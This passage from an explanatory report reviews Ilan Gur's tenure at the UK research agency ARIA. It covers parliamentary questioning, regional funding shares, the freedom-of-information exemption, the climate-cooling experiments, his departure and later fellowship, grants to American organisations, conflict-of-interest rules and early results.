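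MPs at the September hearing also asked where the money went, and Steve Race pointed out that London and the South East received more than half of it. Gur replied that directors choose the proposals that best fit their theses, and that two directors were about to tour the regions to meet researchers.

The share for London and the South East fell from 51% in 2024–25 to 40% in 2025–26, while the share for the East of England, which includes Cambridge, rose from 15% to 28%. The three regions' combined share went from 66% to 68%, so the money had mostly moved within the same part of the country.

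Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had given £10 million. Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest. ARIA had no rule yet on where they could go next, but it was drafting one for the board. He did not expect any of them to leave for at least 18 months, but conceded that some might.

### The dispute over secrecy

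Labour, then in opposition, tried and failed to remove ARIA's exemption from freedom of information requests. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, said the exemption should cause alarm after the scandal over government contracts for protective equipment during the pandemic. Kwarteng answered that ARIA's governance was robust and that MPs could examine its accounts. In 2025 Onwurah pointed out that DARPA itself has to answer freedom of information requests.

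Clifford replied that an exemption does not require secrecy, and that a small agency needs to keep its paperwork down. Gur said that ARIA had chosen to build "in public". It publishes its theses and invites comments, and for the climate programme it has published proposals and contracts. But ARIA chooses what to release, and outsiders usually have no right to anything else. Environmental information is an exception because separate rules cover it. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) is its reply to someone who used those rules to ask about its duty to protect biodiversity.

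### Outdoor climate experiments

Symes's programme, Exploring Climate Cooling, caused the largest public dispute of Gur's tenure. The programme studies ways to reflect more sunlight away from the Earth, for example by brightening clouds. In April 2025 the press reported that ARIA would spend about £50 million on research that included small outdoor experiments.

Some scientists warned that such methods could disrupt rainfall or have other unintended effects. ARIA answered that the experiments would be small and carefully assessed, and would provide data on whether the methods worked and what risks they carried. Gur told the Commons committee that nothing in the programme released toxic chemicals. He said much of the criticism came from people who did not seem to have read the plans, but that ARIA could not dismiss citizens' concerns.

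The campaign group ETC objected to the research itself. It argued in written evidence to Parliament that public money and the government's reputation were making outdoor geoengineering look legitimate, and that the work breached a moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Gur's general defence was that ARIA creates options and elected politicians decide whether to use them. This partly answers the charge about legitimacy, because research does not commit a government to deployment. Gur did not address the moratorium at the hearing.

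When Gardner asked, Gur said the programme's independent oversight committee could not stop an experiment. Its international experts could see all the project information, advised him on which proposals to fund, and could speak publicly about any concern without permission. He argued that a committee with a veto would become cautious and approve only what every member could accept. The board's ethics committee is also advisory. A worried expert could therefore embarrass ARIA, but Gur and Symes still decided whether to go ahead.

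Gardner also said that ARIA eventually had to close one of the geoengineering projects. ARIA later corrected this in a note to the transcript, saying that it had closed none of them and that the programme was continuing.

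## Why did Gur leave ARIA, what is the present role, and how is the tenure judged?

On 27 June 2025, less than three years after Gur took the job, ARIA announced that it was looking for a new chief executive. ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) described the post as "time-bound" by design, to keep the agency open to new thinking. It gave no end date for Gur's term, so the timing was probably at least partly his choice. Gur said there was "no better time than now" to hand over, because his successor would inherit a strong team and several years of funding.

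Gur gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee much the same explanation in September. He said ARIA's first phase was ending because it had built a way of operating, recruited two groups of programme directors and committed about £450 million to research. He also said that the agency should always feel a little like a start-up, and that turnover among its leaders would force it to test old assumptions. Clifford told the same hearing that the dispute over climate experiments had been unpleasant for many staff, but neither man gave it as a reason for Gur's departure.

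### The handover to Kathleen Fisher

On 19 November 2025 ARIA named Kathleen Fisher to succeed Gur. Fisher, a computer scientist, was then running cybersecurity work at the research organisation RAND. Ministers had chosen Gur, but ARIA's chair appointed Fisher, with the Secretary of State's approval. Clifford told MPs that 330 people had applied, although ARIA later put the number at 314.

Fisher had spent years at DARPA, where she started HACMS, a programme that used formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software, to protect military vehicles from hackers. In a 2014 test, hackers tried to take control of a Boeing helicopter in flight and failed. Fisher later led a DARPA office with a $500 million portfolio and more than 50 programmes, whereas ARIA had launched only nine.

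She took over in February 2026. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, published on 30 January, Gur recalled that ARIA's first call for small grants had a three-page application, and that the agency promised a decision within three weeks. ARIA did not yet have systems for signing contracts or paying anyone. He warned that outside pressure to become more conventional would be the biggest risk to ARIA's mandate.

### The present role

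Gur became a senior fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy in April 2026, according to his LinkedIn profile. Its leader, Tom Kalil, worked on science policy in the White House under presidents Clinton and Obama. Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the founding donation, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization*.

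Renaissance Philanthropy helps donors support science without building their own large teams of experts. For example, it launched a fund for AI in mathematics with the trading firm XTX Markets, and the fund announced $18 million in grants in September 2025. The organisation also works with governments. Its news page lists a partnership with SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, and a planned award from Japan's Cabinet Office.

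Neither Gur nor the organisation appears to have published what his fellowship involves, how much time it takes or whether it is paid. Advising donors or governments on research programmes would fit his experience, but that is only a guess.

Imperial College London also lists Gur among the people on its US pages. The page gives a biography but no title or duties at Imperial, so it does not establish that he has a job there. The biography calls him a "founding programme director" at ARPA-E, although he joined about two years after the agency was first funded, and initially as an adviser.

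### The grants to American organisations

On 3 May 2026 the Guardian, working with the investigative outlet Democracy for Sale, reported that ARIA had pledged about £50 million to American technology companies and investors. The recipients included Venture Café, which runs events for entrepreneurs, and Renaissance Philanthropy, which received £13.3 million. Onwurah criticised the grants. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts contain protections.

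Some accounts describe the £50 million as an eighth of an annual budget of £400 million. But ARIA has never spent even half that much in a year. The £400 million is roughly what it had committed altogether by mid-2025. An eighth of that for American companies and investors is compatible with more than 80% for British teams:

£50 million ÷ £400 million = 12.5%

The individual sums in the Guardian's article do not clearly add up to its headline figure. ARIA's quarterly disclosures alone aren't enough to check the total, because each covers only three months, but they show that it depends heavily on the method of counting.

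ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists new agreements worth about £82 million between April and June 2026, after Gur had left. (The total counts a misprinted Oxford grant as £4.4 million.) Three American universities received £18 million, or 22%, mostly through a single £13.6 million grant to Stanford. The British share that quarter was about 77%, slightly below the figure ARIA gave for all its funding, but one large grant can easily cause a difference of that size. The universities are also separate from the companies and investors in the Guardian's headline.

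American organisations can also receive money through British companies. In May 2026, for instance, ARIA paid about £338,000 to Fifty Years Hence Ltd, apparently the British arm of the American investor Fifty Years. This payment would count as British funding if classified by the company's location, but as American if classified by its ownership.

Gur had defended funding foreign teams before the Guardian's report. In September 2025 he told MPs that anyone could apply, but that a foreign team had to convince ARIA that the UK would benefit, either because the team would make the programme more likely to succeed or because it planned to do research in Britain. He said that seven organisations had set up British subsidiaries and that two leading investors in young companies had opened UK offices as activation partners.

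One of his examples was Motif Neurotech, an American company that was setting up a subsidiary in Britain to work closely with MintNeuro, a British circuit designer. In the spring of 2026, ARIA still made its payments, about £600,000, to "Motif Neurotech, Inc", which appears to be the American parent. The parent may have spent the money in Britain, but the subsidiary's existence does not prove that the work has moved there.

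Gur also told MPs that visas could be an obstacle. ARIA could sponsor its own recruits, but scientists who wanted to move to Britain and start a company had a harder time without an employer or university to support them. He thought Britain should particularly want such people.

The former science minister Paul Drayson raised a different objection at a House of Lords hearing on 8 September 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), he asked why most activation partners were based in the United States. He feared they would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors profit from ARIA's best inventions. In his view, Britain's difficulty was turning research into businesses, not attracting investment for discoveries.

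Fisher replied that the partners had to establish British operations and "invest all the money in the UK". Since they are not allowed to use ARIA's grants as investment capital, she presumably meant that they had to spend the money there. She said a company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from, and that American partners could help companies through the stage at which many fail. She added that ARIA was not the only body responsible for making companies want to stay.

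ARIA's figure of more than 80% is evidence against the complaint that British public money is mostly going abroad, but it doesn't settle Drayson's objection, because a company can do all its research in Britain and still send its profits, and eventually its headquarters, to America. The companies the partners have helped are too young to show whether this will happen often. Who owns them and where they are based in five or ten years would be much better evidence.

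### The Renaissance Philanthropy contract and conflict rules

Renaissance Philanthropy announced its partnership with ARIA on 9 October 2024. Gur approved major grants at the time, so he presumably approved this one. ARIA announced his departure more than eight months later, and his fellowship began about 18 months after the partnership. The dates do not show that the contract led to the fellowship, and there is no evidence that Gur had the fellowship in mind when ARIA awarded the contract.

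ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (March 2024) applies to anyone working with the agency. It covers financial and non-financial interests, including potential ones, and aims to stop outside parties from compromising ARIA's decisions.

In September 2025, ARIA was still drafting its rule on programme directors' next jobs. Gur told MPs that a director who began talking to a possible employer would have to tell ARIA immediately and withdraw from decisions involving that employer.

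His answer did not cover chief executives. ARIA does not appear to have said publicly whether a similar rule applied to Gur, or whether he made any declaration about Renaissance Philanthropy. A short statement saying when Gur and Renaissance first discussed the fellowship would answer most reasonable questions.

The government published much more about Clifford, who remained ARIA's chair after Gur left. McDonald (2026), the science minister, explained the case in a letter to Onwurah. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a role at the American AI company Anthropic, and they agreed safeguards with him in August. The news became public on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign as chair.

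McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During that time, Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. Unlike Gur, whose fellowship began after he had left ARIA, Clifford took his new role while still there.

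### Early results

No full independent evaluation of ARIA's first three years appears to exist. The agency's spring 2026 disclosures include a contract with an external evaluator, UEA Consulting, but it was worth £10,350 even after an extension, too little to pay for a serious study of the whole agency.

Most outside judgements so far are brief. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, wrote that the agency had attracted leading researchers but still had to show it could bring about transformational change. At the September 2025 hearing, Onwurah called the talent and range of programmes "very impressive". Fisher told the Lords a year later that ARIA "still has to prove its existence", though she believed it was on track.

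The clearest evidence in Gur's favour is the recruitment of programme directors. None of the eight dropped out, and Gur said that all had worked out, although Clifford had worried that they might produce only four programmes. The record on spreading funding across regions was weaker. When Gur appeared before MPs, the West Midlands had received only 0.8% of ARIA's funding, and he could not explain why. Fisher later conceded that "we are not where we want to be" on regional funding.

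To assess the research itself, Gur watched for early signs such as new technical abilities, scientists from different fields working together, and investment. He said about seven start-ups had come out of ARIA's work by September 2025. His main medical example came from the brain programme. A British-based non-profit that uses ultrasound to alter brain activity found an NHS neurosurgeon through a list ARIA had compiled to help applicants form teams. ARIA then funded them to run a clinical trial for severe depression that drugs cannot treat.

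The neurosurgeon and the non-profit had never met before, so ARIA can reasonably be credited with their collaboration. The trial will test whether the treatment works. As with Activate's companies, it is harder to say how much difference ARIA made to the start-ups.

Gur also cited the programme on climate tipping points, which had helped a two-person company developing autonomous ocean vessels gain investment. He thought its sensors and forecasts could be useful to insurers and financial firms as well as climate scientists. But by mid-2026 ARIA was planning a second call for proposals in the programme, worth £13.45 million, to "pivot funding and strengthen collaboration". This suggests that the original projects were not enough to reach the goal, although directors are expected to change course under the ARPA model when that happens.

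ARIA was also planning more work in several of the fields that Gur's first directors had chosen. It planned to seek partners for another neurotechnology programme and was exploring second programmes in plants and robotics. These plans suggest that ARIA still considers the fields promising, but they are not independent evidence that the first programmes succeeded.

Any early verdict is uncertain because research takes time. Gur gave the example of mRNA, the genetic material used in some Covid vaccines. DARPA funded the technology for several years before there was evidence that it could be useful for immunity, and its value became clear only after about a decade and a pandemic.

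Clifford's test for choosing programmes was that each should be important enough to justify ARIA's existence if it alone succeeded. Most programmes could therefore fail without making the agency a failure, so a count of successful projects would be a poor measure of Gur's work. The few results that would matter most may not arrive until the 2030s.
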